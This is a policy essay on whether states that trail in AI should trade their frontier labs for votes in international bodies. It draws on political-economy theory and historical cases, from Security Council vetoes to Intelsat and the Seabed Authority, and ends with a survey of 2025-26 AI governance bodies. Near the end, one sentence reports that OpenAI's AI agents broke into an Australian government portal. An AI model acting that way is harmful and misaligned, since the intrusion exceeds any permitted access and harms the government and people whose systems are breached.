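Like the poor in a year of riots, a follower about to close its frontier laboratory is strong now and expects to be weaker soon. The theory seems to imply that it should demand a vote while it can, if the alternative is a promise of money. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite can pay out only one year's redistribution at a time, and they assume that one year's payment isn't enough to prevent a revolution. An elite that could hand over 50 at once wouldn't have needed to offer the vote.

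Land reform comes closer to money already paid. South Korea and Taiwan faced a threat of communist revolution after the Second World War, and both gave land to farmers. South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land under a 1949 reform, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that these transfers help explain why neither country became democratic until much later, which would mean that giving people an asset can substitute for giving them the vote.

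The model also depends on the new voters forming a majority and setting the tax rate themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson note that extending the vote to a group too small to create a poor majority would not make redistribution credible. A follower with 12 votes out of 100 is in roughly that position, unless it can join others to block a decision. Even then, it can stop the leader from raising a cap but can't make it hand anything over.

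The elite in this model also cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by saying that excluding people becomes harder once political parties have formed. Voters can also strike or riot, and nineteenth-century governments needed them as workers and soldiers. But the assumption sometimes failed even in the nineteenth century. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup the following year.

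*A Theory of Political Transitions*, a later paper by Acemoglu and Robinson, allows for coups. They find that highly unequal societies are less likely to remain democratic, because democracy costs the rich more there, which gives them more reason to overthrow it. This is bad news for followers, since a decisive AI advantage would make states extremely unequal. They also find that land and education reforms can help stabilise a regime, whether or not it is democratic. Education is especially hard to take back once people have received it.

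Acemoglu and Robinson give a follower good reason to prefer a lasting vote to a promise of future payments. They don't show that the follower should prefer the vote to a large payment now, or that the vote will last if it loses the power that won it the vote.

### Voice already used

A follower can also use its seat early, while the leader still listens. Suppose that in its first two years on a standards committee, it persuades the other members to adopt the pathogen-design test described earlier. Companies hire staff to run the test, and several governments write it into law. If the leader later ignores the follower's votes, the test stays in use until somebody removes it. The leader can defeat a new proposal by doing nothing, but it has to act to remove an established standard, and others may resist.

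Influence over a model's values can last in a similar way. AI companies already consult outsiders about how their models should behave, so a follower might secure a rule like the earlier one against helping to attack power grids. If the company trains the model on that rule and releases its weights publicly, nobody can recall the copies. But users can retrain a copy to remove the rule, and the leader can train a successor without it. Companies now replace their leading models several times a year, so the released model might stay near the frontier for only a few months.

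If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can change the model's behaviour whenever it likes. The rule might survive longer if models help train their successors and pass on what they have learned, but nobody knows how reliably that would happen.

A delay is harder to undo than a standard or a value trained into a model. If a state that trails in AI uses its veto to delay a training run by six months, a later shift in power cannot reverse that delay. Other states may have used the time to repair vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines.

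A rule that a follower has already used its voice to secure can be worth as much as a seat. Suppose the rule is worth 6 to the follower in ordinary conditions. There is a 30% chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage and its models run much of the world. In that case the rule would be worth 60 if it survived, but it has only a one-in-five chance of surviving. Its expected value is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 60 = 7.8, which equals the value of the whole seat in the earlier example, even if the follower never votes again.

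The drawback of using voice early is that the follower can deal only with questions people have already thought of. A committee can't write a test this year for a danger nobody will notice until 2030. A seat is valuable partly because its holder can respond to surprises, and an adopted standard can't replace that ability.

### How much depends on timing and revocability

Seats differ from money already paid mainly in when the follower receives the benefit and how easily the leader can take it back.

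| Benefit | What the follower needs from the leader after the shift | How the leader could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on future decisions | It must respect each result | Ignore the votes |
| Promised instalments or profit shares | It must make each payment | Stop paying |
| Reserves in the leader's banks | It must allow withdrawals | Freeze the account |
| Shares in the leader's AI companies | It must protect foreign owners | Seize or dilute the shares |
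| Power stations the follower has already built | Very little | Sabotage or attack them |
| A standard already in use | It must leave the standard alone | Repeal it or stop applying it |
| Values in a model anyone can download | Nothing for existing copies | Make the model obsolete |

Votes and promised payments are both at the top of the table, although only votes come with a seat. A standard that a state helped set through its seat, and that is already in use, may outlast a bank deposit that the leading state can freeze in a day.

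It still matters whether the follower is offered cash or a seat. A leader can pay cash in full on the day the follower closes its laboratory, but it can't deliver ten years of votes in advance, because nobody yet knows what the votes will be about. A seat also becomes more valuable as the stakes rise, unlike a fixed sum of cash. The follower could therefore have good reason to choose a seat over a fairly large payment if the leader would honour the seat even after pulling ahead. Otherwise, it should take the payment and use any seat it gets as early as possible.

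A follower may not have to choose between a seat and money, because money can help protect the seat. Suppose it receives both and spends 5 of its 20 on a factory that makes parts the leader's data centres can't easily replace. That costs it 4.25 in expected value. If the factory raises the chance that the leader honours the seat after the shift from 5 to 25 per cent, the seat's expected value rises by 0.3 × 100 × 0.2 = 6. The purchase is worthwhile as long as the leader can't soon make the parts itself.

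## What happened to seats when power shifted before

A seat can lose value because its holder grows weaker or because the leading state grows stronger. Both have happened since 1945, though never as suddenly as they might with AI. Some international bodies soon redistributed votes to match the change in power, while others hardly changed them for decades. The political scientist Phillip Lipscy has tried to explain the difference.

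### Why some bodies adjust and others don't

Lipscy (2017), in *Renegotiating the World Order*, compares international institutions with firms. A firm with many competitors has to listen to its customers because they can take their money elsewhere. Members of an international institution have the same leverage if they can get what it provides another way.

Development aid is a competitive field. A government can lend to a poor country directly, pay into a regional bank or found a new one, so a member of a development bank that wants more votes can credibly threaten to leave. Financial crises are harder to manage outside a single large organisation. The rescuer needs a great deal of money at short notice, sensitive information about many countries' finances, and a broad membership to give it political cover when it imposes unpopular conditions. An unhappy member of the IMF therefore has few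 alternatives.

Lipscy expects international institutions that face competition to distribute votes in line with current power or lose members. An institution with no real competitors can keep an outdated distribution of votes and still matter.

Threats to leave don't always work, even for powerful states. In 1984 the United States demanded more say for the largest contributors to UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, where every member has one vote. The other members refused, so it left. Lipscy notes that serious reform came only in 1999 and that the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years. By contrast, he told the Stanford News Service in *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries* that the United States threatened to withdraw its funding from the International Fund for Agricultural Development and got the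 voting rules changed in its favour.

The theory suggests that a follower should want its seat in a body that the leader can't replace. In a body that is easy to replace, the follower would probably lose votes as it fell behind, or keep its votes while the leader worked outside it. New technology can also make a body easier to replace. For example, the leader would no longer need an inspectorate once its own systems could find hidden training runs.

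### The IMF and the World Bank compared

In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015), Lipscy tested the theory on the IMF and the World Bank. They have the same members and internal rules, but the IMF manages financial crises and the World Bank lends for development. If voting shares followed changes in members' economies more closely at the World Bank, as the theory predicts, neither membership nor rules could explain the difference. Lipscy found that bargaining outcomes in the two bodies had diverged sharply in that direction.

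In 1980 Japan had the world's second-largest economy but ranked only fifth in votes at the IMF. It campaigned for more votes at both the IMF and the World Bank, and threatened to withhold contributions. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but it only reached second place at the IMF, tied with Germany, through a review agreed in 1990.

The comparison is imperfect because a member's IMF quota also affects how much it can borrow, whereas the World Bank doesn't link shares to borrowing (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025, *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*). Members might therefore defend their position in the IMF more stubbornly for reasons unrelated to competition.

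China's rise since then fits the theory less well. The table shows percentage shares of the votes. The World Bank figures, from Vestergaard and Wade, run from before 2008 to the 2018 reform. The IMF figures run from before 2006 to 2016, when the fund's latest redistribution of votes took effect.

| | World Bank, before | World Bank, after | IMF, before | IMF, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.3 | 15.9 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
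| Japan | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| China | 2.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Germany | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| India | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Before the reforms, Japan had clearly more votes in the World Bank than in the IMF, as Lipscy's theory predicts. But China has gained slightly more in the IMF, where the theory predicts more resistance. A defender could fairly reply that China used its outside option in development lending when it opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016. China has more than a quarter of the votes there and can veto major decisions. However, if the theory fits both a World Bank that adjusts its votes and one that loses business to a rival, few outcomes would have counted against it.

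### Why the votes have stopped moving

China produces about a sixth of the world's output at market exchange rates. China's share of the World Bank is around 6 per cent, less than half the share the bank's own formula would give it, according to a Center for Global Development study covered by Reuters in The Business Times (*China’s funding of development institutions up sharply*).

The World Bank reviews its shareholding every five years, and the last two reviews left shares unchanged. In the 2020 review, board members with 50.8 per cent of the votes wanted to finish without an adjustment, while those with 21.7 per cent wanted to keep working on one, according to the Development Committee (2021), a group of ministers that advises the World Bank and the IMF. The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) compared members' shares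 with those set by the Bank's formula and found 45 countries under-represented and 144 over-represented. It again recommended no change, because a proposal to issue new shares could not get the necessary 75 per cent of the votes. Poorer members got smaller improvements instead, such as training for board officials and five more places on a secondment scheme.

The IMF has been almost as slow. Its members agreed on the last redistribution in 2010, but the United States, whose approval was needed to reach the 85 per cent threshold, didn't ratify it until December 2015. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota, which would leave relative shares unchanged, according to an IMF paper. The increase still hadn't taken effect by May 2026, when the board moved the deadline for members' consent to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period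 for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). In April the IMF (2026) published principles that call for gradual reform without "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. At the October meeting in Bangkok, China's central bank governor asked for a clear timetable, as TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议* reported. The current review is due to end in 2028, according to Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*.

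Formal rules explain some of this. At the World Bank, each member has a right to keep its share of the capital when the bank issues new stock, and Vestergaard and Wade argue that this lets any shareholder veto its own dilution. Amending the founding treaty takes 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block an amendment alone. It can't block new shares alone, but it can with Japan and Germany, because the three together hold about 26.8 per cent of the votes.

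Politics explains the rest. Vestergaard and Wade interviewed board members and staff and found that the American government was determined to keep China's gains marginal and that Japan would not let China overtake it. One informant said Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea". They also write that Japan agrees to almost anything the United States wants in these organisations, so Washington has a reason to keep Japan in second place.

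The declining states kept their votes partly because the United States wanted them to. The treaty gives the five largest shareholders a board seat each. When China's rise in 2010 left Britain and France tied for fifth, the board let both keep their own seats. It called the measure temporary but later proposed to extend it. This is good evidence that an old seat can protect a state from rising rivals. It is much weaker evidence of protection from the United States, which stood to lose if its allies lost votes. Stone's tests on IMF lending give a similar reason for doubt, because closeness to Washington eased loan conditions and large quotas apparently didn't.

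Small states fared worse at the World Bank, where their voting power shrank even though no votes were taken away. Each member received 250 basic votes in addition to those that came with its shares. That number stayed the same for decades while the bank issued more shares, so, as Vestergaard and Wade report, basic votes fell from more than 10 per cent of the total to 2.8 per cent. A reform that began in 2008 partly reversed the loss, and basic votes now make up 5.55 per cent. A follower with 12 votes out of 100 should make sure that the treaty fixes its percentage, because its share would fall to 6 per cent if the body later created 100 more votes for other members.

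A formula that updates votes automatically could be dangerous for the same reason. The World Bank's formula gives an 80 per cent weight to the size of a member's economy. Suppose an AI body used economic size alone, and the leader began with 25 per cent of world output. If the leader's economy grew tenfold while the others stayed the same, its share of output, and so of votes, would rise to 77 per cent (250 of 325 units). Vote shares that are hard to change frustrate China, but in this case they would protect the follower states, at least on paper.

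### Vetoes in the Security Council

No major international body has more firmly entrenched seats than the UN Security Council. Its five permanent members are the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and each can veto any decision except on procedure. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the approval of two thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent ones, so none of the five can lose its seat by amendment without its consent. When the UN enlarged the council from 11 members to 15 in 1965, it added only temporary seats.

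Britain and France had great empires when they received their vetoes in 1945. They lost nearly all of that territory within about twenty years but kept the vetoes. Lipscy cites a widely used index of national capability on which Japan has ranked above both countries since roughly the 1970s. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget, but neither has a permanent seat on the Security Council.

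The seats still give Britain and France real influence. Together with the United States, they write the first drafts of most resolutions. Japanese diplomats told Lipscy that without a permanent seat, Japan had lacked access to private discussions and had found it harder to shape resolutions on North Korea. A state that has declined to the second rank would probably not get such access if the members were choosing again from scratch.

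#### Suez, 1956

The British and French vetoes proved weak when the two states used them against the United States, the leading power. In October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which wanted to recover the Suez Canal. On 30 October the United States proposed a Security Council resolution calling on Israel to withdraw, and Britain and France vetoed it. The Council then referred the matter to the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which no veto can stop, and the Assembly called for a ceasefire on 2 November.

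Britain could have ignored the Assembly if there had been no run on the pound. The United States refused to help and opposed an IMF loan until Britain complied. Britain agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, a week after the veto. The United States got what it wanted by moving the decision to the Assembly and using its economic power to enforce the result. Neither Britain nor France cast a veto in the 35 years after December 1989, which suggests that they rarely found a direct confrontation worthwhile.

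#### Kosovo, 1999

Russia is a closer parallel to a state that falls far behind in AI, because its decline was quick. It took over the Soviet Union's UN Security Council veto in December 1991, and its economy shrank by roughly 40 per cent during the 1990s. Meanwhile, the United States became the only superpower.

In 1998 Serbian forces were fighting Albanian separatists in Kosovo, then a province of Yugoslavia. The council passed several resolutions demanding an end to the violence, but Russia and China opposed authorising force. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without authorisation on 24 March 1999. Two days later the council voted 12 to 3 against a Russian resolution to condemn the bombing. Britain and France took part in the campaign, so two holders of entrenched seats helped the leading state bypass Russia and China, which held the other two.

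Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, uses game theory to study how a superpower bargains with other states that have vetoes. He finds that the superpower's ability to act outside the council helps it reach agreements that the others would otherwise veto. These agreements usually give the superpower only part of what it wants.

As a simplified example, suppose the pressure on Yugoslavia can range from 0 to 10, with Russia preferring 0 and the United States preferring 10. If nobody could act without the council, Russia would veto any pressure and the result would be 0. Now suppose NATO can act alone at 10, but this is 3 points worse for the United States than the same pressure with council approval, because some allies hesitate and it has to carry more of the burden. The United States will then accept any resolution at 7 or above. Russia would rather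 have 7 than 10, so the two can agree on anything in between.

Russia's veto can lower the result by at most 3, the amount the leader loses by acting alone. If that loss fell to 1, the veto would be worth at most 1, even if the Charter stayed the same. AI could reduce the loss in this way if it let a leader do without foreign bases, troops or money.

The bargain can also fail. If Russia thinks the United States is bluffing, it may refuse to go above 4. The United States then acts alone, so Russia gets 10 and the United States gets 10 − 3 = 7. Both would have preferred a resolution at 8. Voeten finds that uncertainty about whether a superpower would act alone can cause this kind of failure, and he applies the model to the failed negotiations over Kosovo. The same uncertainty can also help the superpower, because the others may authorise an action that it wouldn't have started without them.

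Russia's seat regained some value once the bombing stopped. Russian diplomats had helped persuade the Yugoslav government to give in, and NATO countries wanted UN authority for the occupation. The council adopted Resolution 1244 on 10 June, with China abstaining. The resolution put Kosovo under UN administration but reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty. Kosovo declared independence in 2008 and still hasn't joined the UN, because Russia can veto its admission. But the seat hadn't stopped the war, and the split left "lasting scars in Moscow", according to von Einsiedel, Malone and Stagno Ugarte.

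#### Iraq, 2003

Britain and France took opposite sides over Iraq. On 8 November 2002 the council unanimously gave Iraq a last chance to admit weapons inspectors and threatened "serious consequences" if it refused. The United States, Britain and Spain later proposed a second resolution to clear the way for an invasion. On 10 March 2003 France announced that it would veto the resolution. The sponsors probably lacked the nine votes needed to pass it even without a veto. They withdrew it a week later, and the invasion began on 20 March.

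Going to war without the council's approval was expensive for the United States. The Gulf War of 1991, which the council had authorised, cost about $61 billion, and other countries paid about $54 billion of that. In 2003 the United States paid most of the cost itself. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish territory, and the lack of UN approval was among the objections. The French veto may therefore have raised the war's cost to the United States by tens of billions of dollars, though France and other critics would probably have refused to pay under any voting rules.

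The consequences of acting without the Security Council's approval didn't stop the United States from invading Iraq. In May 2003 the council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers and lifted most economic sanctions on Iraq. France voted in favour because a veto couldn't have undone the invasion, and it wanted some part in what came next.

### Intelsat, where votes followed use

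Intelsat ran the first global network of communications satellites, and some writers now propose it as a model for AI. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in August 1964. Of these countries, only the United States then had the satellites and rockets for such a network. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, represented the United States in Intelsat and also managed the system.

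Comsat, which represented the United States, began with 61 per cent of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.6 per cent. But important decisions required the votes of the largest member plus 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5 per cent at the start. Western Europe had 30.5 per cent and could block these decisions by voting together, because all the other members, including the United States, had only 69.5 per cent.

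The United States had accepted this limit because a satellite link between New York and Paris needs a ground station in France. An American system without partners would have had nobody to connect to. It also used its lead to discourage competitors. In the 1970s, the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, only if the satellite's owners didn't run it as a commercial rival. That condition gave France a strong argument for a European rocket, the Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

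The founders had promised to negotiate a lasting replacement for the temporary 1964 agreement. Under the treaty that took effect in 1973, a member's votes on the board depended on how much it used the system, and no member could have more than 40 per cent. Comsat lost its management role over the following years. As other countries sent more traffic through the satellites, the American share fell to around a quarter in the 1980s. This is the clearest case in this section of a technological leader giving up formal control peacefully, although it did so while its lead was shrinking.

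The United States then bypassed Intelsat. The treaty required members to consult Intelsat before setting up a competing international system, to check that it wouldn't cause Intelsat significant economic harm, but Intelsat could only make a recommendation. In November 1984 President Reagan declared that separate American systems were in the national interest. American regulators soon began to license them, but at first didn't let them connect to public telephone networks, a restriction that protected most of Intelsat's business. PanAmSat launched the first private international satellite in 1988.

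Competition led Intelsat to become a private company within thirteen years. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict its access to the American market unless it privatised, and it did so in July 2001. Many members had come to favour privatisation by then because a treaty organisation was slow to respond to private rivals and new undersea cables. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure that poor countries kept their connections.

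The outcome fits Lipscy's theory well, since Intelsat lost its power to resist once members had an alternative. The followers lost their votes but got cash for their capital. Members or their telephone companies received shares in the new company based on what they had invested, and private investors bought it in 2005 for about $3 billion.

### Mining the seabed with or without the Authority

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) calls the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, the common heritage of mankind. It set up the International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. Developing countries had a large majority in the negotiations and got much of what they wanted. The Authority would limit production and have its own mining arm, and mining companies would have to sell their technology to the Authority and to developing countries. Fifteen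 years after commercial mining began, a review conference could change the system by a three-quarters majority, and the changes would bind even the states that had voted against them.

This gave states that had no mining ships a remarkable amount of formal say. The United States refused to sign, and other industrial countries stayed out too. A 1980 US law already let American companies seek licences from their own government, and the United States arranged with several allies that their miners wouldn't claim the same areas.

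By 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to enter into force, but almost none of them could mine the seabed or pay for the Authority. In July 1994 the General Assembly therefore voted 121 to none, with seven abstentions, to approve a second agreement that rewrote the mining rules. It removed the production limits, the compulsory transfer of technology, and the review conference's power to bind a minority.

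The agreement also changed the voting in the Authority's 36-member council. Members sit in groups, including a group of four major mineral consumers and a group of four major investors. If members can't reach consensus on a substantive decision, it needs a two-thirds majority, and it fails if most members of any group oppose it. Three large investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. The agreement reserved a seat for the largest economy of 1994, the United States, but the seat is still empty because the Senate never approved the treaty.

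Developing countries gave up much of the value of their votes to bring in the leading state. It stayed out, but the concession did bring in most other industrial countries. States without the technology can therefore win a vote and still have to renegotiate the result, because nothing happens until the states with the technology take part.

For thirty years the United States mostly behaved as if it accepted the Authority's role. That changed on 24 April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under the 1980 law, including for areas outside American waters. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In January 2026 the American ocean agency combined the two stages of its permit process into one, and the company filed a new application for about 65,000 square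 kilometres.

The Authority's secretary-general called such unilateral action a breach of international law, and in July 2025 its council ordered an inquiry into whether its contractors were complying with their contracts. The Metals Company holds such contracts through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The Authority's members had also failed to finish their mining rules after years of talks, which gave the company a reason to look outside the Authority.

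Other countries still have some leverage even if the company mines under an American permit. Its main engineering partner, Allseas, is based in Switzerland, and the company has planned to process minerals at a smelter in Japan. Both countries belong to the Authority, so their governments could make the project difficult. But Japan doesn't much want to quarrel with Washington, and the company could in time build a smelter in the United States. The members' votes matter here mostly by influencing what Swiss or Japanese officials do.

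### American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

The United States has also left many bodies outright. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), which took effect a year later. It is due to leave UNESCO again at the end of December 2026. On 7 January 2026, a White House memorandum directed the government to withdraw from 66 organisations, 31 of them in the UN system, including the UN climate convention and the UN Population Fund. Some of the 66 are treaty bodies and others are small committees or study groups, so the count is a poor measure of how much the United States gave up.

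The United States has stayed in the Security Council, the IMF and the World Bank, where it has a veto over important decisions. It has also stayed in the International Telecommunication Union, where countries coordinate radio frequencies and satellite orbits, although it has only one vote there among more than 190. Lipscy's theory would explain both. The United States left bodies where other members outvoted it or that it thought it could do without, and stayed where leaving would harm its interests.

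The United States withdrew mainly because its government changed, not because its power surged. Its share of the world economy at market exchange rates was about a quarter in the 1990s and is about a quarter now. The withdrawals therefore support Henry Nau's advice to ask who governs the leading state.

Some of the abandoned bodies have kept working. In May 2025 the WHO's remaining members raised their compulsory contributions by 20 per cent and adopted an agreement on pandemics. China has since made some large contributions, though The Business Times reports that it isn't filling all the gaps left by Western governments. A seat in the WHO can still be worth having without the United States, because the other members can share information about outbreaks among themselves. An AI body that the leading AI state had left could do less, because the most dangerous training runs would take place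 outside it.

### How closely these cases resemble an AI lead

The cases differ in whether the seat's holder declined or the leader grew stronger, and in how much the leader still needed the other states. The second difference matters more for a comparison with AI.

| Case | Direction of the shift | How long it took | What the leader still needed from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France in the Security Council | The holders declined | About twenty years | Bases, troops and diplomatic support |
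| Russia in the Security Council | The holder declined and the leader rose | Less than ten years | Help in ending the Kosovo war |
| European votes in the IMF and World Bank | The holders declined as China rose | Several decades | Votes to keep China's share down |
| Intelsat to 1973 | The leader's lead shrank | Less than ten years | Ground stations and customers |
| Intelsat after 1984 | The leader gained an outside option | Less than twenty years | Permission to operate abroad |
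| Seabed Authority since 2025 | The leader chose an old outside option | A few months | Ships, smelters and buyers |

Seat holders that declined mostly kept their formal voice, but when the leader gained or used an alternative, the seats either disappeared or stopped governing what the leader did. Six cases can't establish a rule, particularly when the United States is the leader in all of them. But a follower in an AI agreement would face a leader with an alternative if the leader's models kept improving, and the follower might also be in decline itself if it had closed its own laboratory.

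Intelsat began with a technological lead of the kind AI might produce, but the leader's product was useless without foreign partners. A frontier model currently needs imported chips and earns money from foreign customers, but it works even if no one abroad uses it.

The atomic bomb is a closer parallel because of its timing. The United States signed the UN Charter, which gave the Soviet Union a veto, on 26 June 1945 and tested the first nuclear weapon three weeks later. For the next four years, the United States was the only nuclear power, yet the Soviet Union kept its veto and used it dozens of times. The United States stayed in the UN and didn't expel the Soviet Union, but in 1949 it founded NATO, where the Soviet Union had no vote. The Soviet seat therefore kept its formal power despite the sudden American lead in technology, but the United States made its most important security decisions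 elsewhere.

None of the leads in these cases was decisive. In 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. Half a century later, NATO could bomb Yugoslavia without Russia's vote, but no American weapon could have reliably stopped a Russian nuclear attack.

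## What seats over AI states hold today

The Soviet Union kept its veto during the American nuclear monopoly because it had obtained the veto before the monopoly began. States without frontier AI have no comparable power over AI. As of December 2026 they can speak in two United Nations bodies, vote on technical standards, attend summits and join an organisation that China has founded, but none of these bodies can stop an American training run.

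### Bodies that followers can join

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They write a yearly summary of research, in which they must not prescribe policy. Every UN member can speak in the Dialogue, whose meetings end with a summary by the co-chairs. Neither body may deal with military AI.

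The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. States that trail the United States in AI outvoted it, but the panel they won only writes reports. Chatham House, a London research institute, thinks the UN generally can't override states on technology, and warns that the search for consensus may water down whatever its members agree on.

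Standards committees come closer to giving states that trail in AI a real vote. The main one for AI is a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, two international organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Each country has one vote. A draft passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it. If 40 countries voted, any 11 could defeat a draft, but the United States couldn't do so alone.

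Companies can ignore these standards unless a law or contract requires them. World trade rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards, with exceptions that include national security, but don't require governments to regulate AI training. A country can also partly disregard a vote it loses. In 2006 ISO members rejected a Chinese security standard for wireless networks in favour of a rival one that American companies backed. China later required phones with Wi-Fi to support its own standard, but let them use the international one too.

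At the AI summits, each government decides whether to sign the closing statement. China and the United States both signed the first one, in Britain in 2023. About 60 countries signed in Paris in 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States signed a statement of voluntary aims in New Delhi in February 2026.

The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists 10 African states, 12 Asian states, Russia, Brazil and others. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total later reached 38. The Russian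 business site Клерк.ру reported that the agreement took effect on 26 November, at least for Russia.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organisation (WAICO) as independent and committed to "extensive consultation", but mentions no voting rule and no power over members' models. At the first WAICO summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Neither request would give members a vote on what China trains. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without any authority. That may be true, but much of the influence would probably be China's over the other members,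 while states that are behind in AI want influence over those that lead.

| Body | Members | How it decides | Can it bind the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The experts agree on a report | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion, then a summary by the co-chairs | No |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies | One vote each, with a two-thirds majority | Only where a law or contract adopts the standard |
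| AI summits | States that the host invites | Each state signs or refuses | No |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Consultation among members | Not the United States, which hasn't signed |

Many states have no seat even in these weak bodies. In 2024 a UN advisory group found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 belonged to none. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that companies and campaigners take part in many of these talks, but states still set the agenda and make the decisions. The talks mostly produce soft law, meaning commitments that no court enforces.

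### What Washington and Beijing have stated

The American government openly opposes binding global rules. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, criticizes international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation and says Chinese companies have influenced some of them. It tells officials to promote the American approach in these bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump conceded that the technology has some dangers but said the United States wouldn't allow global regulation that stifled it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported.

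China's official texts promise much more to states that trail in AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for greater "representation and voice of developing countries" and for equal rights in AI whatever a country's size. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. It also quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

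China gives up little by making these promises as long as the bodies it supports can't inspect its laboratories. Chatham House thinks China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. A body that enforced a cap on training would need at least some of that information. The United States refuses to create seats with strong powers, and China has so far offered seats with weak ones, so a follower gets about the same control over frontier training from either.

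### Decisions made elsewhere

On 25 September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing's statement calls it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise match closely. The two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither accepted a limit on what it may build.

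The talks have since become somewhat more specific. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), mentions only keeping AI under human control. At the time of the meeting, the two governments had not settled how the incident channel would work and still disagreed about American restrictions on AI chips.

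Other states have no part in this. They can discuss military AI in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but those work by consensus, so the United States or China can block any result. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing also leaves other states out, although incidents already affect them. Veja reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government portal, and the channel gives Australia no right to be told about future cases.

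The American government has also dealt directly with its own companies. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and in early October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". No foreign government is a party to the accord, though it deals with questions a follower might hope to influence from a standards committee, such as who checks a company's safety work.

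### Who has a say in how models behave

A state that trails in AI might instead try to influence the documents that companies use to shape their models' behaviour. The companies say they have consulted members of the public and experts, but they describe no formal role for foreign governments.

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge model answers on contested subjects. It compared their judgments with its Model Spec and changed some passages where the two differed. The participants answered as individuals, and OpenAI decided which changes to accept. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said it had sought comments from experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology. It also said the constitution covers its general-access models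 and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A change to the text might therefore not apply to a model built for the American armed forces.

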